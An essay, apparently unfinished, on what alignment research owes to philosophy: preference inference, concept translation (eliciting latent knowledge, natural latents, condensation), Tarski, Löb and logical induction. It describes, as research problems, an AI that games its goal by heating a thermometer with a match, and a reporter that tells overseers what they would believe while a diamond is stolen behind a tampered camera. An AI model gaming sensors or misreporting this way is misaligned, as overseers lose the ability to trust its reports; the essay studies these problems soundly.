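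However, computer scientists have made something like Rationalization exact. The Boltzmann formula assumes that people mostly do what is good for them by their own lights. Armstrong and Mindermann report that it explains human behaviour better on several data sets, but that repeated mistakes of the same kind distort the inference. A method from 2019 charitably assumes that a person is nearly rational in this sense, and departs from that assumption as the evidence requires. Armstrong and Mindermann called the method a promising first try, but Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that its developers concluded it faced significant practical challenges. Skalse and Abate also describe a 2021 study in which a wrong model of how people choose led to large errors in the inferred reward, which became smaller as the model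 improved.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) comes closer to Davidson, because its method infers what a person wants together with how she understands her situation. In its example, a walker in a grid maze can reach some goals only by using notches in the obstacles, and may not realize this. An observer who assumes that she understands the notches will conclude that she prefers the goal she walks to. But she might have preferred another goal and thought she couldn't reach it, and an observer who infers her preferences and her understanding together will allow for that.

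*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that people already know which option is best and considers someone who is still learning how to act. If we know only that her average shortfall from the best policy eventually disappears, we can in general infer only her preferred action in each situation. If her mistakes also follow something like the Boltzmann formula, the error in the inferred reward has a limit that depends on how often she visits each situation. But the paper points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option, so the formula is not a good model of people with limited abilities.

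*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers people for whom attention takes effort. It uses a 2015 theorem that a person's choices in two or more environments are consistent with her doing as well as she can, given that effort, exactly when a certain set of linear inequalities has a solution. This makes the assumption of rationality testable, because there may be no solution. If there is a solution, there are usually many, and each attributes a different set of values to her.

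*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies the Boltzmann formula to people who compare a language model's answers. Developers usually use the same β for every comparison. The paper proposes lowering β where bias is likely, so that those comparisons count for less, though someone still has to decide which preferences are biases. For example, if people tend to prefer confident answers, correct or not, a vote for a confident answer would be weak evidence of its quality.

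### Did they get this from philosophers?

Armstrong and Mindermann cite Hume, the political philosopher John Rawls and the economist Paul Samuelson, but not Davidson, Quine or David Lewis. They call their result an instance of Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is, though the proof doesn't use that claim. Skalse and colleagues relate their work mainly to economics, where researchers have long studied how far preferences can be inferred from choices. Skalse and Abate mention Samuelson's idea of revealed preference, which is older than Davidson's article.

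The computer scientists seem to have rediscovered the problem. They may have known about work they didn't cite, since Armstrong was at the Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty. But Davidson and Lewis had also drawn on decision theory, so the resemblance is not surprising. On the difference test, the apparent rediscovery counts against the claim that radical interpretation contributed to the theorems.

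Armstrong and Mindermann reached much the same conclusion as Lewis. People often agree about each other's motives, so they infer that we must share some assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that we didn't learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and leave finding a minimal set to later work. Lewis's six constraints would have been a reasonable place to start, though none of them is precise enough to implement on a computer.

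### Alice's program

Lewis also let his interpreter look inside Karl, and Armstrong and Mindermann try this with Alice. Suppose she is a program with two possible versions. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches Bob's bet if the chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if the chance is *below* a half. Anyone who read the code could tell which Alice wants money and which wants Bob, even though both make the same move.

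If Alice were human, we would probably just watch what she did on a night when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we already make a great many normative assumptions whenever we interpret people this way. Reading the code also requires an assumption, because a variable called P_win might not stand for the chance of winning. A human brain has no variable names, so we would first have to find out what its states represent.

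## Can a machine's concepts be matched to ours?

Even when we find out what a machine's states represent, we may have no words for those things. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and categories it uses to represent the world. We state goals in our own ontology, as when we ask a machine to keep a diamond safe or a patient healthy. The goal has to pick out the right things in the machine's ontology, which may contain nothing that corresponds to "healthy".

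### Goals that outlive a world model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early paper on the problem, describes an agent that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, so its goal is defined in terms of things that its new model may not contain. The programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't depend on the model, but then the agent could meet its goal by holding a match to the thermometer instead of warming the region as they intended.

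De Blanc's method translates each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one, then scores the new state by the average value of the old states. The best translation lets either model stand in for the other as accurately as possible. If we translate a state from the new model to the old one, take an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts for that action. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

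His example is an agent in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of a search program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third squares. The right end kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, as we would hope.

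This case is easy because the agent can see the right end. If the agent's goal had been to stand on the third square of four, the same translation would give a value of 1 to the fourth square of the new corridor and about 0.5 to the middle one. Whether those values are acceptable depends on why the programmers cared about the third square, and neither model contains that information. The method is also too slow for large models, as its inventor acknowledges.

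Some goals refer to things that don't exist. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, repeats an example about people who care what happens to ghosts. A machine that knows there are no ghosts is then in a difficult position. He mainly worries that a superintelligent machine would have options that our concepts don't fit well. He imagines humans who serve ants and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They farm anteaters, release them next to ant colonies and spear them. The ants would be better off without humans, but they couldn't have forbidden anteater farms because they have no concept of one.

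### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021) describes a machine that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The machine must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the machine to report facts like this, which the video doesn't show.

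The obvious plan is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. Its training examples would be cases simple enough for people to know the answers. But at least two reporters would answer all of these examples correctly. The direct translator converts the predictor's model into ours. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every position (*x*, *y*, *z*), the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. When a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

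This is underdetermination again, as in the coin game, and mistakes make it worse. If the people who label the training examples get even one wrong, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it copies the mistake. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, calls the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty, and relates it to a problem called ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they propose a training method, look for a conceivable machine on which it would fail, and start again. Philosophers test an analysis on strange cases in much the same way.

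### Rabbits, Gödel and water

Quine doubted that there is always a right translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She could translate it as "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" fit just as well, since none of these is ever present without the others. Pointing twice and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one wouldn't settle the question, because she would first have to translate "is the same as". If she translated it as "belongs with", the speaker's answers would fit rabbit parts too.

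Quine concluded that several translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and yet conflict with each other. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. It is a stronger claim than underdetermination. If two theories of physics fit all the evidence, one of them might still be true, but Quine thought that when two manuals fit all the speech dispositions, no further fact makes one right and the other wrong.

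Kripke and Putnam thought that what a word refers to depends partly on the world outside the speaker's head. In lectures from 1970, Kripke pointed out that all many people know about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If a man called Schmidt had really proved it and Gödel had stolen the proof, those people would still mean Gödel when they said "Gödel", because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to the people who first gave it to him. Putnam (1975) imagined a planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids apart, but he held that "water" already meant H₂O on Earth and XYZ there.

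On Quine's view, several conflicting ways of matching a machine's concepts to ours will fit its behaviour perfectly, and no further test will show which is right. On Kripke and Putnam's view, there is usually a right match, but we may not find it by looking only inside the machine, because two identical networks could represent different things if they learned in different surroundings. For example, if the vault's predictor had seen only glass replicas during training, its "diamond" state might stand for glass.

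Kripke and Putnam can also explain why the human simulator is wrong even when everyone watching would agree with it. "Diamond" refers to a certain kind of crystal, whether or not anyone can tell it from a fake. Their work also offers some hope for the agent with the temperature goal, since "water" kept referring to the same substance after chemists discovered its composition.

However, their view doesn't provide a procedure. A sample of water is also a sample of liquid, so something has to determine whether the first speakers were naming water or liquid. This problem is close to Kripke's own question about "plus". Putnam changed his mind in the late 1970s. He argued that we can reassign what every word refers to while keeping every true sentence true. If someone replies that causes determine reference, he argued, we can reinterpret that sentence too.

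### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts much more agreement between the concepts of different minds than Quine's rabbit might suggest. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, starts from the idea that an abstraction summarizes the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. You need a stove's temperature to predict how it will warm a room, for example, but not the position of every molecule. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts work this way, and a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones.

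*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when such agreement is guaranteed. A latent variable is a quantity that a model includes but nobody observes directly, such as a coin's bias. Given two observations, X₁ and X₂, a latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions.

1. (Mediation) Once you know the latent, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
2. (Redundancy) You can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

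Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The first batch helps you predict the second only because it is evidence about the bias, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. It meets the redundancy condition approximately, because either batch gives nearly the same estimate of the bias. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, for example, each batch will almost always contain between 650 and 750 heads. Similarly, you can measure the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any one chunk, and once you know the temperature, the details of that chunk give you almost no further information about a distant one.

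The theorem concerns two agents with different models, say a person and a machine. It assumes that they divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, that they assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent meets the mediation condition in its own model. Under these assumptions, the person can be certain that her latent is computable from the machine's, whatever latent the machine uses, if and only if hers is natural.

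The proof is short. Redundancy means that each batch of flips contains all the information about the person's latent. The batches are independent once we know the machine's latent, so anything they have in common must be in that latent too. For the other direction, the machine can use the whole record of the first batch as its latent, because the batches are independent given that record. The person's latent must therefore be computable from the first batch alone and, by the same argument, from the second batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

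This can fail if each batch is a single flip. The bias still meets the mediation condition, but one flip provides very little information about it. A machine whose latent was the first flip would satisfy all the assumptions, and nobody could recover the bias from that flip.

The theorem still works when the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for the majority side of a batch (the side that came up more often), which is a cruder quantity than the bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side of the other (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

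### Does the theorem answer Quine?

Wentworth and Lorell credit Quine with popularizing the problem they address, that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. The 1975 article they cite is about rival theories that fit the same evidence, and the theorem is a good partial answer to it. If two models satisfy the theorem's assumptions, a natural latent in one is always computable from the other, however much the models differ.

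The mediation assumption is fairly mild. If a network reads X₁ and then predicts X₂, its complete internal state in between satisfies the assumption, because everything that affects the prediction has to pass through that state. But this means the theorem guarantees only that the information is somewhere in the state, just as a coin's bias is somewhere in a list of 1,000 flips. The machine may have no separate concept of bias.

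The theorem doesn't resolve Quine's argument about translation. "There is a rabbit here" and "there is an undetached rabbit part here" are true in exactly the same situations, so each is computable from the other. The theorem therefore treats them as the same latent, and we can't use it to determine which one the speaker means. This hardly matters for safety, because a machine that protects every undetached rabbit part will also protect the rabbits. Quine's rival translation manuals agree about everything anyone could observe, whereas the two reporters would disagree as soon as somebody opened the vault.

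More importantly for safety, the theorem assumes that the machine doesn't predict better than we do. In the vault example, a thief has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, and the predictor takes this into account when it predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond. A person looking at the same evidence would assign different probabilities, so the second assumption fails where we need help. Wentworth and Lorell allow the two agents to disagree about other observations, but the guarantee covers only those on which they agree. The first assumption also gives the translator a shared way of dividing up the observations, though finding one might have been part of her task. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even when a translation must exist, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

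Quine seems to have influenced only the question behind the theorem. The proof uses probability and information theory alone, and the same result could have come from another of the paper's motivating questions, about when a scientific concept will survive into the next theory.

### Condensation

A natural latent is one undivided quantity, but people have many concepts that depend on each other. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The notebooks should be arranged so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explain differential equations, the clerk carries the same explanation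 twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Moving the explanation to a third notebook, tagged with both subjects, avoids this.

The notebooks play the role of concepts. A condensation is perfect if the clerk never has to fetch more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations for the same questions approximately correspond. We can nearly recover each concept in one from its counterpart in the other plus related, more general concepts. *A summary of Condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result.

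One example is a set of 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones, and another generates all the points at once from a single block of numbers. Both do badly on questions about most small sets of points. A model with separate variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape that the clusters share does much better, because even one point gives a fairly good idea of where the centre of its cluster is.

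Demski notes that a perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat's later survey of open problems, gives the example of a picture of a tree. We can't judge the tree's overall shape well without looking at some of its branches, so information about the shape is hard to separate from information about the branches unless the tree is much larger than they are. In a similar example, a random walk, he expects each concept in one system to correspond to a few concepts in the other. He would also like less artificial examples.

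According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. In condensation, the concepts depend on which questions people want answered. But once those questions are settled, the mathematics gives conditions under which only one set of concepts is right, up to translation.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

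Whether real networks satisfy conditions like these is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the fact that people have successfully merged separately trained networks, and a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues called *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

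Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. They checked whether the pictures a vision model treated as most similar had captions a language model treated as most similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

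In 2025 Rishi Jha and others at Cornell translated between the internal representations of different text models without any matched pairs of examples. This is impressive because they had less to work with than the linguist in Quine's story, who sees the rabbit when the speaker says "gavagai".

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect some convergence. It assumes that a set of hidden concepts generates both the text and the word that comes next. If the possible next words are varied enough and the text so far almost determines the concepts, a language model's representation of a text *x* is approximately

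**A** × (the log-probabilities of the concepts, given *x*) + **b**,

where **A** is a fixed matrix and **b** a fixed vector. Two models that met these conditions would therefore contain different mixtures of the same ingredients. But the theorem begins by assuming that there is one true set of concepts, so it can't be evidence that there is.

The experiments have a similar weakness. Nearly all these networks learned from text and photographs made by people, who chose what to write about and what to photograph. The networks' concepts may match because the world divides naturally into those categories, or because the networks learned from what humans selected. To find out, researchers would need to compare systems that learned about the world in ways that don't depend on humans.

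### What do all games have in common?

Chris Leong prompted GPT-4 to write a criticism of the natural abstraction hypothesis and posted it on LessWrong. The criticism is based on Wittgenstein's idea of language games, the activities in which words have their use, such as a builder calling for slabs. Its argument is that abstractions can't be fixed or universal because words mean different things in different activities and their meanings change over time.

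Wittgenstein himself makes a stronger argument in sections 66 to 71 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. He considers board games, card games, ball games and a child throwing a ball at a wall. They differ in how much they involve competition, skill and luck, and he finds no feature that all of them share. Their similarities overlap like those between members of a family. We can draw a sharp boundary around "game" for a particular purpose, but people used the word perfectly well without one. Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition therefore seems to fail, because there is no shared feature you could recover from each game on its own that makes it a game. A machine with other purposes might group these activities differently without having missed anything.

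Wentworth replied that Wittgenstein had become too caught up in language, though he said he had read only a little of the later work. He pointed out that words and concepts don't match one to one. The same word can refer to different natural abstractions in different contexts, and the hypothesis is about the abstractions. This is a good answer to what GPT-4 wrote. If "gentleman" once meant a man of noble birth and now means a polite one, people have moved the word from one concept to another, and both concepts may be natural.

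The reply is a weaker answer to the argument about games, because that argument concerns how we group things, whatever we call the groups. It also needs an account of concepts that doesn't depend on how people use words. Natural latents are one such account, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* reports that philosophers disagree even about what kind of thing a concept is. Otsuka's *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (2024) distinguishes four mathematical approaches to modelling concepts. In any case, engineers can't ignore words, because people state their goals in words. Leong added that the situations in which people use language influence which concepts they form.

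Wittgenstein only partly supports Leong, however. Later in the book he suggests that anyone who thinks certain concepts are absolutely correct should imagine some very general facts of nature being different, because other concepts will then make sense. This implies that our concepts suit the world as it is, and machines will operate in the same world. One participant in the discussion expected a weak form of the hypothesis to hold for a similar reason, since most things that last need to model whatever helps them survive. Another expected it to hold for most concepts but fail for moral ones.

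That guess seems reasonable. "Temperature" and "diamond" probably transfer well. But "harm" looks more like "game", because it's hard to find a feature that makes a broken leg, a stolen inheritance and a ruined reputation all harms, and that you could identify from each case alone.

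## What do formal safety results about truth and logical uncertainty owe to philosophy?

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proposed that any definition of truth should imply that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. He then proved that no consistent language rich enough for arithmetic can give a definition of truth for its own sentences that meets this condition. Safety researchers took an interest in this theorem because a machine that reasons about its own conclusions may need some way to express that they are true.

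### The liar

Tarski's proof makes the ancient liar paradox exact. We can give every sentence of arithmetic a number, so that statements about numbers can also be about sentences. Kurt Gödel had found that, for any property arithmetic can express, some sentence is equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. If arithmetic could express "true", it could also express "not true", so some sentence G would be equivalent to "G is not true". By Tarski's test, G is true if and only if G, so G would be true if and only if G is not true. This is a contradiction, so arithmetic can't express "true". Tarski therefore defined truth for a language only in a richer language.

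In ordinary speech, though, people use the one word "true" for everything. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, pointed out that we can't always tell from a sentence's wording whether it will lead to a paradox. Suppose Jones's only remark about the Watergate scandal is that most of what Nixon says about it is false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about it is true. If exactly half of Nixon's other remarks about Watergate are false, Jones is right if and only if Nixon's remark about him is false, that is, if and only if Jones is wrong.

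Kripke's theory lets some sentences be neither true nor false. It starts with no verdict on any sentence that contains "true" and adds verdicts in stages. "Snow is white" comes out true, then "'snow is white' is true" does, and so on. No stage withdraws a verdict, so the process eventually reaches a point where another stage would add nothing. Every sentence then has the same status as the claim that it is true. Neither the liar sentence nor "this sentence is true" ever gets a verdict.

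MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) argues that this kind of solution is unsatisfying because the language can't express which of its sentences lack a truth value, and because many ordinary statements may lack one when a system reasons about itself. Kripke had admitted a similar limitation. In his theory the liar sentence isn't true, but the language the theory describes can't express that.

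### Trusting a successor

Arithmetic can't define truth, but it can define provability, because a proof is a finite text that a simple program can check. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that says, in effect, "I am provable" is provable. Martin Löb answered with the theorem used to prove that two FairBots cooperate. If arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then arithmetic proves φ. His proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

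1. From any proof of L, arithmetic can construct a proof of φ, because L says that φ follows if L is provable, and the proof shows that it is. So arithmetic proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable".
2. We assumed that arithmetic also proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Together these give "if L is provable, then φ".
3. But that is what L says, so arithmetic has just proved L.
4. Arithmetic can check this proof, so it proves that L is provable, and φ follows by step 2.

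If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Levine notes that this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described how Löb's theorem limits a machine that builds other machines. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to switch on a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent can't predict everything the successor will do, but it can tell that the successor will act only on proofs in T. To rely on those proofs, the agent needs to prove in T that if T proves an action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a particular action only if it can prove the action safe. The agent would therefore have to check the successor's actions one by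 one, which defeats the purpose of building it.

The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker system, since T may be able to prove that the weaker system makes no mistakes. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the last. This is the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around it but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They wanted agents that "tile", meaning that each builds another with the same goals and safeguards.

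People change how they think without proofs, so a machine may not need them either. One defence of the research is that a machine might change itself far more often than a person does. If one change in a million goes wrong, a billion changes would produce about a thousand mistakes. This is a reason to want very reliable checks, but it doesn't show that the machine must prove its own proof system sound.

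### Giving the liar a probability

If a system can't be certain that its own conclusions are true, perhaps it can assign them probabilities. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano brought this idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where he worked on it with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Their 2013 paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, gives a language a symbol P for the probabilities that the system assigns to the language's own sentences. They require P to obey a reflection principle, for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

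if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

If the system's probability for φ lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. For example, a system that gives rain a probability of 0.6 must be certain that this probability is between 0.5 and 0.7.

The probabilistic counterpart of the liar sentence is a sentence G that is true exactly when its own probability is less than *p*, for some *p* between 0 and 1.

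1. If P(G) < *p*, the system is certain that P(G) < *p*. But that is what G says, so P(G) = 1, which isn't less than *p*.
2. If P(G) > *p*, the system is certain that P(G) > *p*. It is then certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0, which isn't greater than *p*.
3. The only possibility left is P(G) = *p*.

The system can't be certain of this last equation. If it were, it would be certain that P(G) is not less than *p*, and therefore that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. The reflection principle avoids this because it applies only to intervals. If *p* is 0.7, the system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.699 and 0.701, or within any smaller positive margin of 0.7. But it gives a probability of 0.7 to P(G) being very slightly below 0.7, and 0.3 to its being exactly 0.7 or very slightly above. From outside the system, we can see that P(G) is exactly 0.7 and that G is therefore false, but the system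 can't be certain of either.

The paper proves that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them. A truth value must be either true or false, while a probability can lie in between, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that all the probabilities can be made consistent with one another. The draft describes this construction as similar to Kripke's, which leaves some sentences without a truth value. Kripke's theory also ends at a fixed point, although he reached it by assigning truth values in stages.

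MIRI announced the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem and, apparently, the first definition of truth expressive enough for a system to reason about itself. That description is a little generous, since P is a probability and not a truth predicate. The reflection principle also holds in only one direction. Many older theories of truth keep only half of Tarski's requirement, letting us infer the claim that a sentence is true from the sentence, or the reverse, so a probabilistic theory that does the same is less surprising.

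The safety work later influenced philosophy in turn. *How to express self-referential probability*, a philosophical paper that cites the draft, applies Kripke's stages to a language that can talk about probabilities. It rewrites the principle using "true": if it is *true* that φ has at least a certain probability, then the system is certain that φ does. For a sentence like G, the claim about its probability may be neither true nor false, so the argument above cannot begin.

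### Bets and the digits of π

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, a statistician, used bets to argue that a reasoner's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. In their argument, your probability for a statement is the price at which you would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If you give 60 per cent to rain tomorrow and 60 per cent to no rain, a bookmaker can sell you both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay, so you lose 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against you if your prices obey the laws of probability.

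The argument also covers logical relations. If A implies B, your price for A mustn't be higher than your price for B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how demanding this is with the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If that statement is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so even "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. You must then be as sure of it as you are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if you have never calculated the digit. A bookmaker who has calculated it can make a Dutch book against anyone who hasn't. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because only a reasoner who already knows every logical truth is safe from the bookmaker.

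The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. The philosopher Ian Hacking (1967) proposed a weaker standard, on which your probabilities have to respect an implication only once you know about it. The philosopher Daniel Garber (1983) connected the problem to one that Clark Glymour had raised in 1980. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. But if you are already certain of a fact, taking it into account again can't change your probabilities. Garber suggested that physicists had learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the orbit. An ideal Bayesian would have known that from the start, so we need an account of how people can learn it.

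These proposals allow for ignorance of logical truths but don't specify how confident someone should be before working out the answer. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably give 7 a probability of about 10 per cent, but Hacking's standard would also accept 90 per cent.

### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction is MIRI's answer. It can be illustrated with a community of mathematicians that publishes a few more theorems every day. Each day, before most of the proofs are in, a reasoner has to post a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement. Traders decide what to buy and sell based on these prices. Each trader is a computer program that must produce its orders for day *n* in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

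A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible profits don't. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader may show a loss until somebody publishes the proof, but from then on each share is worth $1, so its profits grow by 50 cents a day without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call any reasoner whose prices meet this criterion a logical inductor, and they prove that a computer program can be one.

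They prove most of their other theorems by showing that a trader could get rich if the prices lacked some good property. For instance, the price of any statement must eventually settle, because if it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time. They use similar arguments to show that the prices obey the laws of probability in the limit.

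A logical inductor is guaranteed to learn patterns long before anyone can prove the individual cases. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to believe the next one. If a fast program lists one theorem a day, the inductor's price for the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, even if proving that theorem would take a million years. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to price "the *n*th digit is a 7" at about 10 cents.

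It also handles a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a sentence reads "my price on day *n* will be below 80 cents". If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. If the price were higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell. As *n* grows, the price of such sentences approaches 80 cents, much as P(G) had to equal *p*, but this time a program can calculate the prices.

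Logical inductors get some of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for agents that rely on proofs. An inductor already gives a statement a probability of about 95 per cent or more, conditional on its later giving that statement more than 95 per cent. This self-trust result allows for sentences like the liar, where the future self is bound to be wrong. An inductor that learns from proofs in arithmetic also becomes nearly certain that no proof of up to a trillion symbols, or any other length a program can compute, contains a contradiction. It never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent, and Löb's theorem only rules out proving consistency. A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't choose actions, so these results don't establish when an agent should switch on a successor.

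### Why nobody runs it

The algorithm combines all the polynomial-time traders into one fund, giving less and less money to traders further down the list and capping each one's losses. Every day it finds prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. The limit is 50 cents on the first day and halves each day after that, so the fund never makes more than $1 in total. If any trader could exploit the market, the fund could too, so no trader can.

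Suitable prices always exist because the traders' orders have to change smoothly as prices change. If a trader would buy at one price and sell at a higher one, it does neither at some price in between. The algorithm finds these prices by trying one list of fractions after another. To test a list covering 50 statements, it may have to consider all of the roughly 10¹⁵ combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use".

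The main limitation is that the guarantees don't apply to any particular day, and a faster computer wouldn't change that. You could set every price to zero on day 23 and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, because one bad day can't give a trader unlimited profits. Nor can any program calculate, for every theorem, a day by which the inductor will be confident of it. We could use such a program to decide whether any statement is a theorem, which is impossible. Solomonoff's bound also left open when bad predictions would come, but it did limit the total loss from them.

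### What is borrowed and what is new

The criterion is a modified version of the betting argument.

| | Ramsey and de Finetti | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| A probability is | a fair price for a bet | the price of a share worth $1 if the statement is true |
| The opponent is | any bookmaker, however much logic he knows | any trader that runs in polynomial time |
| The reasoner fails if | she is certain to lose on some set of bets | a trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk |
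| The laws of probability hold | immediately | in the limit |

Limiting the opponent's computing time removes the demand for omniscience. The bookmaker who knows the 87,653rd digit of π does no harm unless he has a fast method that keeps working for later digits. Hacking and, later, Ellery Eells had called for a weaker betting argument of roughly this kind. The limit itself comes from complexity theory, and Garrabrant and colleagues credit Scott Aaronson's arguments as an inspiration.

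The idea of learning from a market draws partly on a 2012 machine learning paper, and the practice of pooling many predictors comes from Solomonoff. The combination seems to be new, as do the smoothness condition, the proof that a program can meet the criterion, and the theorems about learning patterns before proofs are available.

There is fairly good evidence that philosophy made a difference here. Garrabrant and colleagues call the Dutch book arguments a key inspiration and describe their approach as close to Hacking's in spirit, though they consider his methods unsatisfactory. They also list 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, many of them proposed by philosophers. They designed the algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, which are two of these properties, and proved that ten others follow. In 2017 they published a short account for specialists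 in reasoning about knowledge, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, which takes its title from the philosophers' problem.

On the other hand, statisticians and economists learn the betting argument, and two of the earliest people to see the problem with assuming logical omniscience, Good and L. J. Savage, were statisticians. A MIRI researcher who had never read Hacking could have started from their work.

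The list of properties also served as a test of the philosophers' proposals, and one of them failed. In 1964 Haim Gaifman suggested that as a reasoner checks more and more numbers and finds that they all have some property, her confidence that *every* number has it should approach certainty. No computable method can satisfy this condition while also being consistent in the limit, so logical inductors do not satisfy it.

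### From "necessarily" to "provably"

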